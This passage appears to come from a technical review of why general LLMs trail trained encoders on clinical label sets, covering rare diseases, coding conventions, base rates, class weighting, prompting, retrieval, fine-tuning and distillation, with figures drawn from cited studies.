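Accuracy was generally lower in collections with more ultra-rare diseases, but MAC Medline does not fit this pattern well. Its share of ultra-rare diseases is about the same as RareBench's, yet accuracy on it was as low as on the Phenopacket Store. Its cases come from reports published after 2022, so the LLMs were less likely to have been trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues judged this kind of leakage to be a risk for 18 of the 19 pooled results, and they rated all 19 at high risk of bias. They found prevalence figures for only about half the diseases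 in the Phenopacket Store. A link between prevalence and accuracy is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly.

A comparison within one collection is more convincing. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs the symptoms and signs, listed in standard terms, of 2,000 patients from the Phenopacket Store. They defined ultra-rare diseases more loosely, as those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. Eight small open-weight LLMs were right at the first attempt in about 40% of the less rare cases and at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Every patient's data had the same format, so the format can't explain the drop.

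Larger models did better but still missed most ultra-rare cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, was right in 18.6% of them, or 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. The drop for the small models shrinks to a factor of two to six when each disease counts equally, so a few difficult diseases with many patients account for part of it.

LLMs may miss these diseases because they have read too little about them, but the evidence is mixed. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, the gap between less rare and ultra-rare ones barely changed, though they had too few matched pairs to rule out this explanation. They also tested a search program that compares a patient's symptoms with a curated profile of each of 8,553 diseases. It ranked the right disease first in only 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, not clearly better than the largest LLMs. The program had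 a profile of every disease, so missing knowledge can't be the whole problem. The same symptoms probably often fit several genetic diseases that only further tests can tell apart.

Training a model on some rare diseases does little to help it diagnose others. Nguyen and colleagues describe MINT, a small Llama model fine-tuned to diagnose rare genetic diseases. On outside data, its first suggestion was correct for 47.6% of patients whose disease had been in the training set and 7.0% of those whose disease had not. An LLM that instead looked up relevant information reached 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases. An encoder would have scored zero on them because it can only choose from the fixed list of diseases it was trained on.

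## Why does a general model fail on a fixed set of labels?

An LLM with extensive medical knowledge can still assign the wrong category, for at least four reasons. It may not have the local labelling rules, its answer may not fit any one category well, it has no information about how common each category is at the hospital, and it sometimes fills its list of diagnoses with near-duplicates or text that isn't a diagnosis. Experiments best support the missing rules and missing base rates as causes, although neither explains all the errors. A trained classifier learns both from labelled cases, but learning how common each category is also makes it less likely to predict the rare ones.

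### Local conventions

Labels often follow rules that medical knowledge alone doesn't reveal. Under the US rules for ICD-10, for example, coders record "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia after a hospital stay but not after an outpatient visit. *KREL* (2026), a paper on automatic coding, argues that LLMs do not inherently contain such rules and so break them. LLMs' training data probably includes the published ICD guidelines, but it can't include the private definitions of a single registry or research group.

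If missing rules cause the errors, adding the rules to the prompt should help. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, using 120 outpatient notes that experts had coded twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 47.4 when prompted to reason step by step, and adding detailed coding instructions raised that to 55.6. This is still low, which suggests that missing rules are only part of the problem. The weaker Claude 3 Haiku stayed at 27 with or without the instructions, so a model can also fail because it can't apply the rules it has.

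The annotation guidelines that human labellers follow also helped an LLM mark disease names in text. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), accuracy improved most for the category with the clearest guidelines.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of definitions, although it used political texts rather than clinical ones. The researchers prompted LLMs with the category names alone, then with names and written definitions. In a separate test, they swapped the definitions so that each name came with another category's definition. The table gives F1 weighted by category size for the first test. For the second, it shows how often the models' answers matched the original meaning of the names and how often they matched the swapped definitions.

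| Texts | Mistral-7B, names → with definitions | Llama 3.3 70B, names → with definitions | Mistral-7B after the swap, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 66.5 → 65.8 | 66.4 → 65.2 | 56% / 11% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12) | 44.9 → 54.8 | 59.1 → 70.4 | 21% / 13% |
| Party platforms (49) | 39.4 → 40.4 | 44.3 → 48.5 | 30% / 3% |

Definitions raised the scores by 10 or 11 points for political violence, where the categories depend partly on who attacked whom. They did not help with protests, where category names such as "rally" and "march" are mostly clear without them. We would expect this pattern if missing rules contribute to the errors. The results for party platforms are harder to interpret because the prompts with definitions usually listed only the 30 categories closest to the text.

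The swap test shows that a model may not follow a definition given in the prompt. Mistral-7B applied the original meaning more often than the new one in all three datasets. Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on labelled texts. Agreement with the original meaning rose by 5 to 29 points, while agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one of six comparisons. A model trained on a hospital's old labels may therefore keep applying the old definition after the hospital changes it.

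However, a model that ignores an absurd definition might still use a sensible one. The models in the swap test were also small. GPT-5.4 did use the stroke registry's rules when the prompt included them.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to check how much missing rules matter for a particular model. Reviewers sort recurring errors by whether the written rules are incomplete or ambiguous, the LLM misapplied clear rules, or the reference label doesn't follow the rules. If most errors come from misapplied rules, better definitions will probably not help much.

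### From a diagnosis to a category

An LLM may give a reasonable diagnosis that doesn't fit any single category. In *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why three LLMs did badly on orthopedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The categories were spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other and unknown. A worn hip joint, for example, could fit three of these, because it is a musculoskeletal problem that affects bone and is located in the hip. According to the paper, the LLMs tended to give free-form or mixed diagnoses, which the researchers then had to force into one of the six categories.

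The explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The LLMs were small, open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and one listed as "DeepSeek Open". On 18,000 notes with equal numbers in each category, their macro-F1 ranged from 7 to 28. If the test had five categories rather than six, Zephyr's scores in Hindi and Punjabi would match those from giving every note the same label. That could be a mapping failure, for instance if the software assigned a default label to any answer it couldn't match, or the model itself could have repeated one answer.

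The same LLMs did much better on the full collection of about 135,000 notes, where some categories were far more common than others. Their macro-F1 averaged 48 to 61 across the languages, and Zephyr's macro recall rose from about 20% to 61%. The different mix of categories can't explain the rise in recall, because recall within a category doesn't depend on how many notes belong to the others. The prompt, the mapping or the kind of notes must also have differed. If mapping were the main problem and the researchers used the same method in both tests, it should have lowered the LLMs' scores in both.

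The best encoder scored 86 to 89 on the full collection, far above the LLMs. But some of the published encoder scores are impossible. One F1 is given as 92.1, with a precision of 71.2 and a recall of 85.6, but F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall.

In *CliniBench*, Grundmann and colleagues measured how often an LLM's answer exactly matched the official wording of an ICD code and so needed no mapping by software. For Qwen2-72B-Instruct, exact matches made up 5% of answers with no solved examples and 63% with five. With five examples, 41% of the exact matches were correct, compared with 20% of the answers that needed mapping.

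Mapping errors could explain some of that difference, but vague or meaningless answers are also more likely both to need mapping and to be wrong. For the smaller Qwen2-7B, the two figures were almost equal, at 32% and 30%. Grundmann and colleagues tried three mapping models, and average macro recall ranged only from 10.0 to 10.7. Better mapping software of the same kind would probably not close much of the gap with encoders.

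When an LLM writes the codes itself, it can also pick the wrong disease from the right family. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did this, for example by coding hypertensive heart disease with heart failure instead of without it. Its F1 was 43.0 when codes had to match exactly and 53.8 when they only had to match two levels up in the ICD hierarchy.

A short label set largely avoids both problems, because the prompt can list every category and the software can block any other answer. GPT-5.4 did well with 89 categories under those conditions. Mapping is therefore a better explanation for errors with a thousand codes than with six. If an LLM chooses from a list of six and still gets the answer wrong, the error must have another cause.

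### Base rates

A base rate is the share of patients who have a condition before anyone looks at their individual findings. Bayes' rule combines it with the findings. If $\pi$ is the base rate of disease $D$ and $x$ stands for the findings, then

$$P(D \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid D)\,\pi}{P(x \mid D)\,\pi + P(x \mid \text{not } D)\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that 80% of patients with the disease have certain findings and 20% of other patients do. The findings then favor the disease 4 to 1. If the disease and its absence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of disease is

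$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 80\%$$

If the disease affects only 2% of patients, the same findings give a very different answer:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.98} = 7.5\%$$

In a group of 1,000 patients, 20 have the disease, and 16 of those 20 have the findings. Another 196 patients have the findings but not the disease, out of 980 without it. So only 16 of the 212 patients with the findings have the disease.

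A fine-tuned encoder learns how common each diagnosis is from its training cases, for example that one accounts for 2% of them. A zero-shot LLM may have learned how common a disease is in the general population, but a hospital's patients are a different group. The same lump is more likely to be cancer in a patient at a cancer center than in one at a village clinic, so the right label can differ between the two.

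A model can also fail to use a base rate it has, as people often do. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons gave too little weight to base rates in written cases. In one example, a wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5% was only about 15% likely even after a positive scan. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Newer models are better at medicine in general, but *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the few errors made by five current LLMs were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning or concerned evolving science.

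*Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base rates matter by changing only what the prompt implied about them. For each of 322 published radiology quiz cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the patient's history and a description of the images, then gave three possible diagnoses.

| What the prompt said about the setting | Correct diagnosis among the three |
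|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% |
| A radiology quiz, where rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% |
| A primary care clinic | 59.9% |

The model evidently adjusts its diagnoses to the setting. In one case, it missed an unusual infection linked to a contraceptive device until the prompt said the case came from a quiz. Falsely telling the model that the cases came from primary care lowered its accuracy by shifting its diagnoses towards common diseases, but the same shift would probably help in a real clinic.

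The changes are small, at about 16 cases each way, and the prompts differed in more than base rates. The quiz prompt told the model that its goal was to answer correctly, and may have helped it recall published cases from its training data. The prompts also contained no actual frequencies, so the experiment doesn't show how well an LLM would use a table of local base rates.

Brown and colleagues' results with GPT-4 also fit the base-rate explanation. Adding five similar patients to the intensive care prompt improved GPT-4's Brier score but barely changed its AUROC. The examples probably indicated that few patients are transferred, but didn't improve the model's ability to identify which ones.

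Assuming the wrong base rate for a disease can't by itself cause a poor AUROC, because it shifts every patient's odds by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. *MedJev* (2026) notes that developers can correct the probabilities afterwards without retraining the model, but this correction won't improve a poor ranking.

Some LLMs do rank patients poorly. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B on 660 hospital patients. The models received each patient's vital signs and laboratory results as text and were asked whether the patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The average AUROC was about 50, no better than chance, whether the researchers used the LLMs' stated probabilities or the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". These were yes-or-no questions about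 well-known conditions, so mapping can't explain the failure either.

Mistral's stated probabilities also don't seem to have reflected how common the conditions were. They differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 27 percentage points for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, and 59 points for heart failure, which 11% had. If the errors were all overestimates, the model gave each condition an average probability of about 70%.

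Gao and colleagues then trained boosted trees on the LLMs' internal vectors. For sepsis, these trees ranked patients almost as well as trees trained on the original measurements. The vectors therefore contained useful information about the patients, but the LLMs needed labelled cases to turn it into a good prediction. Labelled cases show both the base rate and how much weight to give each finding, but only the weights can explain the better ranking.

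*TRIAGE* (2026) found the same kind of trouble in a newer model, GPT-5.1, which trailed a trained neural network by 7 and 47 points of AUPRC on two sets of irregular hospital measurements. AUPRC also depends only on how the model ranks the patients.

Base rates matter more when a model has to choose among categories for a single patient, as with discharge codes. If the findings fit a common disease and a rare one equally well, the model should choose the common one.

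### Output habits

An encoder gives each category exactly one score, so it can't name the same disease twice. Nothing prevents an LLM from repeating a disease in its list, and each answer it writes makes related words more likely to follow.

Grundmann and colleagues examined 20 admissions on which Qwen2-72B, with and without instruction tuning, had done especially badly. Near-duplicates were a problem in 80% of the predictions made with one solved example, 75% with five, and 50% with chain-of-thought.

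The models also gave answers that weren't diagnoses, such as procedures, copied parts of the note and placeholders like "diagnosis 1, diagnosis 2". Without instruction tuning or solved examples, 65% of the errors came from text that made sense but didn't answer the question. One solved example made meaningless text more common in 20% of cases, perhaps because the model copied the example's format and not its purpose.

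The experiment's design may have contributed to this behavior. Guided decoding forced each model to write exactly 20 entries of 3 to 70 characters, although patients had only 10 to 18 codes on average. A model that ran out of diagnoses before the 20th entry had to repeat itself or write something irrelevant.

These percentages don't show how common the errors are, because Grundmann and colleagues selected cases with low recall. Duplicates are unlikely to be the main reason that encoders did better. The LLMs had a higher macro-F1 with five solved examples than with none, even though near-duplicates were frequent in the five-example setting. A firmer test would remove duplicates and procedures, let the model continue until it had 20 distinct diagnoses, and measure recall again. If recall hardly changed, these output problems would explain little of the gap.

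### Why a trained classifier has the opposite weakness

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. With a weight for each category, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training cases, $y_i$ is the correct category for case $i$, $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that category, and $w_{y_i}$ is the category's weight. In ordinary training, every weight is 1.

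The disease that affects 20 of 1,000 patients shows why this loss favors common categories. A classifier that starts by assigning every patient a 50% probability of disease has a loss of 0.69. If it learns only to assign everyone a 2% probability, the loss falls to 0.10. This is a reduction of about 86% without using any patient's findings, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier still misses all 20 patients with the disease.

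A classifier can learn from the findings and still assign nobody to the disease. If it has learned them perfectly, it gives a 7.5% probability of disease to the 212 patients with the findings and 0.5% to the others. Both probabilities are correct, but both are far below the 50% needed to assign a patient to the disease.

Class weights make errors on rare categories more expensive. A common formula is

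$$w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $n_k$ is the number of training cases in category $k$. With two categories, disease and no disease, the weights are 25 and about 0.51. One missed patient now counts as much as 49 healthy ones. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of disease by 49, which raises the score for patients with the findings from 7.5% to 80%.

Lowering the threshold for the category has the same effect here. With ordinary training and a threshold of 2%, the classifier flags everyone who scores 7.5% and no one who scores 0.5%.

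| Approach | Score with the findings | Threshold | Patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary loss | 7.5% | 50% | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Classifier, ordinary loss | 7.5% | 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 |
| Classifier, weighted loss | 80% | 50% | 16 of 20 | 196 |
| LLM that treats both options as equally likely | 80% | 50% | 16 of 20 | 196 |

With full weighting, the classifier behaves like the LLM that ignores base rates. It finds more of the rare cases but raises the same false alarms, and its scores are no longer realistic probabilities. When patients' scores vary more than in this example, smaller weights or higher thresholds can find some of those extra cases with fewer false alarms.

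Neither method adds information about what a rare category looks like. In *Automated Protocol Suggestions for Cranial MRI Examinations Using Locally Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Boschenriedter, Rubbert and colleagues (2025) used weights of this kind to sort 410 German referrals into nine types of brain scan. The largest category had 218 referrals and the smallest, epilepsy scans, had nine, so each epilepsy referral counted about 24 times as much in training as one from the largest category. The best encoder's recall was still 53% for epilepsy, compared with 91% for the largest category.

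The researchers didn't report a version without weights, so the benefit of weighting is unknown. Recall also depended on more than the number of cases. It was 78% for pituitary scans, which had 11 referrals, but only 51% for brain scans without contrast, which had 36. A referral for a pituitary scan probably names the gland, while the need for contrast is harder to infer from the text.

*CliniBench* suggests that the choice of threshold accounts for much of the encoders' trouble with rare codes. GatorTronS had an AUROC of 92 on the hospital-wide ICD-9 data and 89 on ICD-10, so it usually ranks patients well despite its low macro-F1. Tuning its thresholds raised the macro-F1. But if a category has only a handful of training cases, the ranking itself may be poor, and then no weight or threshold will recover the missed patients.

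## How much do prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning recover?

Better prompts make up much of an LLM's deficit only when the model lacks a rule that someone can write down. Adding similar past patients to the prompt brings an LLM closer to a trained encoder on the average discharge code, but hardly helps with the main diagnosis. Fine-tuning helps the most, and in two recent studies the larger fine-tuned LLMs outperformed encoders trained on the same cases. None of these methods solves the problem of rare categories.

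### Definitions and rules in the prompt

Writing better instructions takes little effort, and the stroke registry's revised prompt shows that it can work. Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, measured the effect one step at a time. They tested extraction, where a model copies out every phrase that belongs to a category, rather than classification, where it assigns the patient to one. The test set was 208 texts about rare diseases. The categories followed local conventions: "disease" excluded rare diseases, "symptom" covered only what a patient feels, and "sign" covered what someone else can observe.

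The basic prompt for GPT-4o named the category and the output format. The researchers then added a definition, and then rules against mistakes they had seen on other texts. The table gives F1 for each version and for the more resource-intensive methods discussed below. The last column comes from an earlier study of the same collection.

| Category | Basic prompt | With definition | With definition and rules | Best with solved examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | BioClinicalBERT (encoder), fine-tuned |
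|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 61.4 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 70.4 |
| Disease | 25.3 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 70.2 | 49.1 |
| Sign | 39.2 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Symptom | 9.0 | 16.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 61.4 | 64.8 |

Definitions alone helped with two categories and hurt the other two. The rules helped more with rare diseases, where recall rose from 44% to 58%. One of these rules told the model to list abbreviations as separate names. For signs, the definition and the rule against including symptoms made GPT-4o leave out too many signs, and recall fell from 36% to 22%.

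GPT-4o also had trouble distinguishing signs from symptoms. Of 182 phrases that it wrongly listed as symptoms, the annotators had marked 101 as signs. This distinction is harder to follow than a concrete instruction about abbreviations, because it depends on many small decisions by the annotators that no short definition contains.

### Asking for reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting usually lowers accuracy on clinical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks, including classification, extraction and summarizing. They prompted each model once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, with otherwise identical instructions.

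With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models did worse on average. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while the largest gain was 2.2. Weaker models lost more. Part of the loss may come from answers that the scoring programs could not parse, since longer responses leave more room for formatting errors.

The losses also grew with the length of the reasoning. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, even though harder cases lead to longer reasoning, because Wu and colleagues compared each case with the same model's direct answer. But the pattern doesn't prove that length causes errors, because a model that misinterprets a note may also generate more text about it.

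Chain-of-thought prompting did not help with discharge codes either. In *CliniBench*, it lowered macro-F1 for 11 of the 12 LLMs on hospital-wide admissions. The best of them, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, fell from 13.1 to 12.8. With chain-of-thought, six models listed the main diagnosis more often and six less often.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and many current ones reason before answering without being prompted to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, identified more ultra-rare diseases when it reasoned. Reasoning may well help a strong model work out a diagnosis that nobody has written down, but many of the tasks in the large comparison only required the model to find what the text already stated.

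### Forcing the format

Guided decoding prevents unusable answers by forcing a model to follow a set format, but it doesn't help the model choose the right answer. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* on nine open-weight LLMs, which had to extract phrases from Japanese case reports and sort them into more than 100 categories. For seven of the models, guided decoding changed F1 by between −1.4 and +0.8 points. The best F1 among those seven without it was 33.7, so they were mostly choosing wrong phrases or labels in a valid format.

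The other two models write out their reasoning before answering, and they performed worse with the constraint. LLM-jp-4-32B fell from 15.0 to zero when the software applied the format to the whole response, including the reasoning. It scored 17.2 when the constraint covered only the final answer, although this version also allowed a longer output. For reasoning models, it is better to constrain only the format of the final answer.

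### Similar past patients

Retrieval gives an LLM some of the local knowledge that an encoder gets from training. A search program compares a new patient's admission note with the hospital's past notes and adds the most similar ones to the prompt as examples, with their recorded diagnoses. The LLM doesn't change, but the hospital needs labelled records and has to pay for a longer prompt.

Grundmann and colleagues tried three ways of finding similar patients. The first, BM25, is a standard search formula that counts the words two notes share and gives more weight to unusual words. The second uses a small language model to turn each note into a vector and looks for the nearest vectors. The third does the same with an encoder trained to predict discharge codes, so notes with similar outcomes should lie close together.

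They also built an ideal retriever to find the upper limit. It cheats by looking at the new patient's recorded codes, and it picks past patients whose codes overlap most with them. If $A$ is the new patient's set of codes and $B$ is a past patient's, the overlap is

$$\text{Similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

A patient with 9 codes and a past patient with 16, sharing 6 of them, would have a similarity of 6/12, or 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen2-72B-Instruct on hospital-wide admissions, with the encoder GatorTronS at its default settings for comparison.

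| Examples in the prompt | Macro recall | Macro precision | Main diagnosis among the 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Five random patients | 18.9 | 12.3 | 41.6% |
| Five by shared words (BM25) | 25.3 | 15.8 | 53.0% |
| Five by general similarity of the text | 21.9 | 13.9 | 52.6% |
| Five by the trained encoder's vectors | 24.3 | 14.6 | 53.0% |
| Five by the ideal retriever | 32.0 | 20.8 | 62.6% |
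| GatorTronS, without an LLM | 30.5 | 22.7 | 80.9% |

Five examples retrieved with BM25 raised Qwen's macro-F1 from 13.1 to 17.6. This closed most of the gap to GatorTronS at its default settings (18.5) but only about a third of the gap to GatorTronS with tuned thresholds (26.0). Macro-F1 rose for all 12 LLMs in the benchmark, by 1 to 7 points.

Retrieved examples hardly improved prediction of the main diagnosis. Qwen gained only 1.4 points after trailing the encoder by 29, and four of the six instruction-tuned LLMs did worse than with no examples. Even with the ideal retriever, Qwen remained 18 points behind GatorTronS. This may be partly because the overlap formula gives every code equal weight, so two patients can match on high blood pressure, diabetes and long-term medicines even if they came to the hospital for different reasons. A retriever that favored the main diagnosis or supplied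 more than five patients could narrow the gap further.

Random examples lowered recall by about 8 points and the main-diagnosis score by about 10, so the benefit of examples does not come from showing the format. The simple word count also did at least as well as the neural methods on nearly every measure. Using the trained encoder, BioMedBERT, as a search tool makes little sense in any case, because its own list included the main diagnosis for 78% of patients, while the LLM's did so for 53% with examples chosen by BioMedBERT.

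Retrieval raised the LLM's precision but lowered its recall for both common and rare codes. Grundmann and colleagues found this effect strongest for the less frequent codes, so retrieval made the rare-code problem worse in one respect. Five similar patients mostly have common codes, so the examples steer the LLM towards what the hospital usually records. The LLM thus becomes somewhat more like the encoder, following base rates more closely but predicting rare diseases less often.

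In the rare-disease texts, adding solved examples to the prompt helped most with categories that had unusual definitions. GPT-4o's F1 on "disease" rose from 31.4 to 51.8, slightly above the fine-tuned encoder's. Examples chosen for their similarity to the new text worked better than random ones. Adding four such examples raised the cost of a query from 0.19 to 0.64 US cents at April 2025 prices. Gains were negligible beyond about eight examples. Performance on symptoms didn't improve, however many examples the prompt contained.

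Retrieving medical facts was much less useful. Xi and colleagues added one or two short disease definitions from Orphanet to the prompt. This raised F1 on signs by 3.0 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but adding two definitions lowered F1 on rare diseases by 10.8 points. GPT-4o could probably state most of these facts without retrieval. It lacked the annotators' labelling habits, which a medical reference work does not contain.

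### Fine-tuning on the hospital's own cases

Fine-tuning changes the LLM's weights, which takes labelled cases and specialized processors. Developers often reduce the cost with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights $W$ as it is and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full training adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with thin tables of width 16 adjusts 160,000.

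*MERLIN-DDx*, published in November 2026, is the best comparison of fine-tuned LLMs and encoders on diagnosis because it trained both on the same 7,299 admissions. It also separates learning the correct codes from learning the reasoning that leads to them. Frick and colleagues gave the LLMs that wrote the reasoning up to four rounds of 30 attempts at each step of a case. At the coding step, about 40% of the training examples reached the required micro-F1 of at least 55 against the recorded codes. The rest kept the answer without reasoning.

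The table gives macro-F1, with micro-F1 in brackets, on 2,184 test admissions.

| Model | Untuned | Trained on codes alone | Trained on codes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.1 (1.2) | 3.5 (33.4) | 10.4 (43.6) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.0 (19.7) | 11.3 (44.1) | 13.0 (39.8) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 11.2 (30.7) | 14.5 (47.0) | 18.2 (48.8) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 13.1 (33.6) | 16.6 (47.3) | 20.9 (50.7) |
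| MedGemma, 27 billion | 7.6 (29.4) | | |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 11.8 (29.7) | | |
| BioClinical ModernBERT (encoder), 150 million | | 8.2 (26.4) | |
| GatorTronS (encoder), trained on far more admissions | | 25.5 (29.3) | |

When trained on the same 7,299 admissions as the fine-tuned LLMs, the 150-million-parameter encoder had a slightly higher macro-F1 than the untuned MedGemma, a medical LLM 180 times its size. But Llama 3.3 and the two larger Qwen3 models beat the encoder without any tuning, and so did every Qwen3 model trained with reasoning. That number of admissions seems too small for an encoder to learn over a thousand codes, whereas an LLM starts with some knowledge of most of them.

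GatorTronS, an encoder trained on more data, has the highest macro-F1 in the table. It assigned about 34 codes per admission, three times as many as the best Qwen3 model. This finds more rare codes but also adds many incorrect ones, which explains its much lower micro-F1. A hospital that wants a short, mostly correct list would prefer the fine-tuned LLM.

The size of the encoder's data advantage is unclear. Frick and colleagues say that GatorTronS learned from 50 to 80 times as many admissions. But the encoder comes from *CliniBench*, whose ICD-10 training set for hospital-wide admissions has 66,736 notes, about nine times as many. Adding all the benchmark's other training sets would raise that to about 32 times.

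GatorTronS's score could also be too high. Both studies drew on the same hospital's records, and *CliniBench* used 70% of its notes for training. Unless the researchers matched the two splits, the model was trained on many of these test admissions. The effect may be small, since GatorTronS scored a similar 26.0 on the *CliniBench* test set.

### Labels or reasoning?

For the 32-billion-parameter model, training on codes alone raised macro-F1 by 3.5 points, and adding reasoning raised it by another 4.3. The corresponding gains in micro-F1, which gives common codes more weight, were 13.7 and 3.4 points. Predicting common codes evidently depends on learning what the hospital records, which a model can learn from the codes alone.

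The extra gain from reasoning is less certain at some model sizes than the table suggests. Frick and colleagues repeated the training only for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its three runs with reasoning scored 11.6, 13.6 and 13.9 on macro-F1, and its three with codes alone scored between 11.2 and 11.4. The advantage is small at that size, and reasoning lowered the average micro-F1 by 4 points. The larger differences at other sizes are probably real, but each comes from a single training run.

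The trained models also did little reasoning when tested, going almost straight to the codes in 72% to 100% of their valid answers on the coding step. The benefit must therefore come from what the model learned during training, or from the short reason that each training answer attached to each code. More coding practice had a similar effect. In a development test at 8 billion parameters, including every coding example twice raised the codes-only model's score from 9.5 to 12.5. Adding filtered reasoning instead raised it to 12.9, and doing both raised it to 16.0.

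Better scores did not come with better explanations. Two clinicians rated an LLM's explanations for 42 admissions without knowing which had been through filtering. At the coding step, the explanations supported the specific code 67% of the time, with or without filtering.

Rare codes improved but remained poor. The table divides the 32-billion-parameter model's F1 by how many training admissions had the code.

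| Training admissions with the code | Codes in the test | Untuned | Codes alone | Codes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 153 | 26.3 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| 10 to 99 | 349 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 23.3 |
| Fewer than 10 | 328 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The best model scored below 10 on the rarest group, which makes up 40% of the codes in the test. Reasoning helped most with the middle group, which had enough training cases for the models to connect reasoning with a code. When the full code had to match, not just its first three characters, no model had a macro-F1 above 5.4, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better when trained on codes alone.

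The fine-tuned LLMs would probably perform worse in a hospital than they did in this test, for two reasons. First, the researchers excluded 61% of candidate admissions because an online encyclopedia did not list the diagnosis for the patient's main complaint, so medical texts cover the remaining diagnoses well. Second, 18% of the test admissions belong to patients who also appear in the training data. For these patients, the 8-billion-parameter model found 67% of the chronic conditions that were in the same patient's training record and 25% of those that were not, so it had partly memorized individual patients.

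### The same reversal in Japanese

The Japanese extraction study has a similar result on a different task. Before fine-tuning, the best of the nine LLMs had an F1 of 33.7, compared with 83.6 and 84.1 for two fine-tuned BERT encoders. After fine-tuning on the same 1,672 sentences, the eight LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 88.2 and 91.4. The ninth, with 1.8 billion, scored 83.3, about the same as the encoders.

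The task was particularly hard for the untuned models because the prompt listed category names such as "value-others", which mean little without the annotation rules. Fine-tuning taught the LLMs those rules, as it had already taught the encoders. The medical LLMs again had no consistent advantage over the general models they were paired with.

The LLMs' lead also depended on the output token limit, which has nothing to do with language ability. With a limit of 900 tokens, the same eight fine-tuned models scored 81.7 to 83.0, slightly below the encoders. Their output reached that limit on about a fifth of the 433 test sentences, which contained half of all the phrases to be found. Encoders label words in place, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Han and colleagues got the higher LLM scores by raising the limit to 2,600 or 4,096 tokens. If the limit is too low, encoders could easily appear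 better in a benchmark.

Fine-tuned LLMs don't always outperform other classifiers. On the rare-disease texts, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini clearly outperformed the encoder on two categories and was level or slightly behind on the other two. At the Korean children's hospital, boosted trees predicted triage levels better than a fine-tuned LLM. The LLMs' advantage appears when there are many categories that text describes well, and mostly in models with several billion parameters or more.

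### Training a small model on an LLM's labels

A hospital can also have a strong LLM label thousands of past notes and then train a smaller model on those labels, a method called distillation. The LLM is the teacher and the smaller model is the student. If the teacher supplies only its chosen label for each note, the student trains with the usual cross-entropy loss and treats that label as the correct one. If the teacher also supplies its probability $q_{ik}$ for each category $k$, the student can learn from all of them:

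$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} q_{ik} \log p_i(k)$$

Here $p_i(k)$ is the student's probability for category $k$ in note $i$, and $N$ is the number of notes. If the teacher gives a label a probability of 60%, training the student this way preserves that uncertainty, while training on the label alone treats the label as certain. Developers often have to use labels alone. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), on software that removes personal details from notes, did so because its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned text without probabilities.

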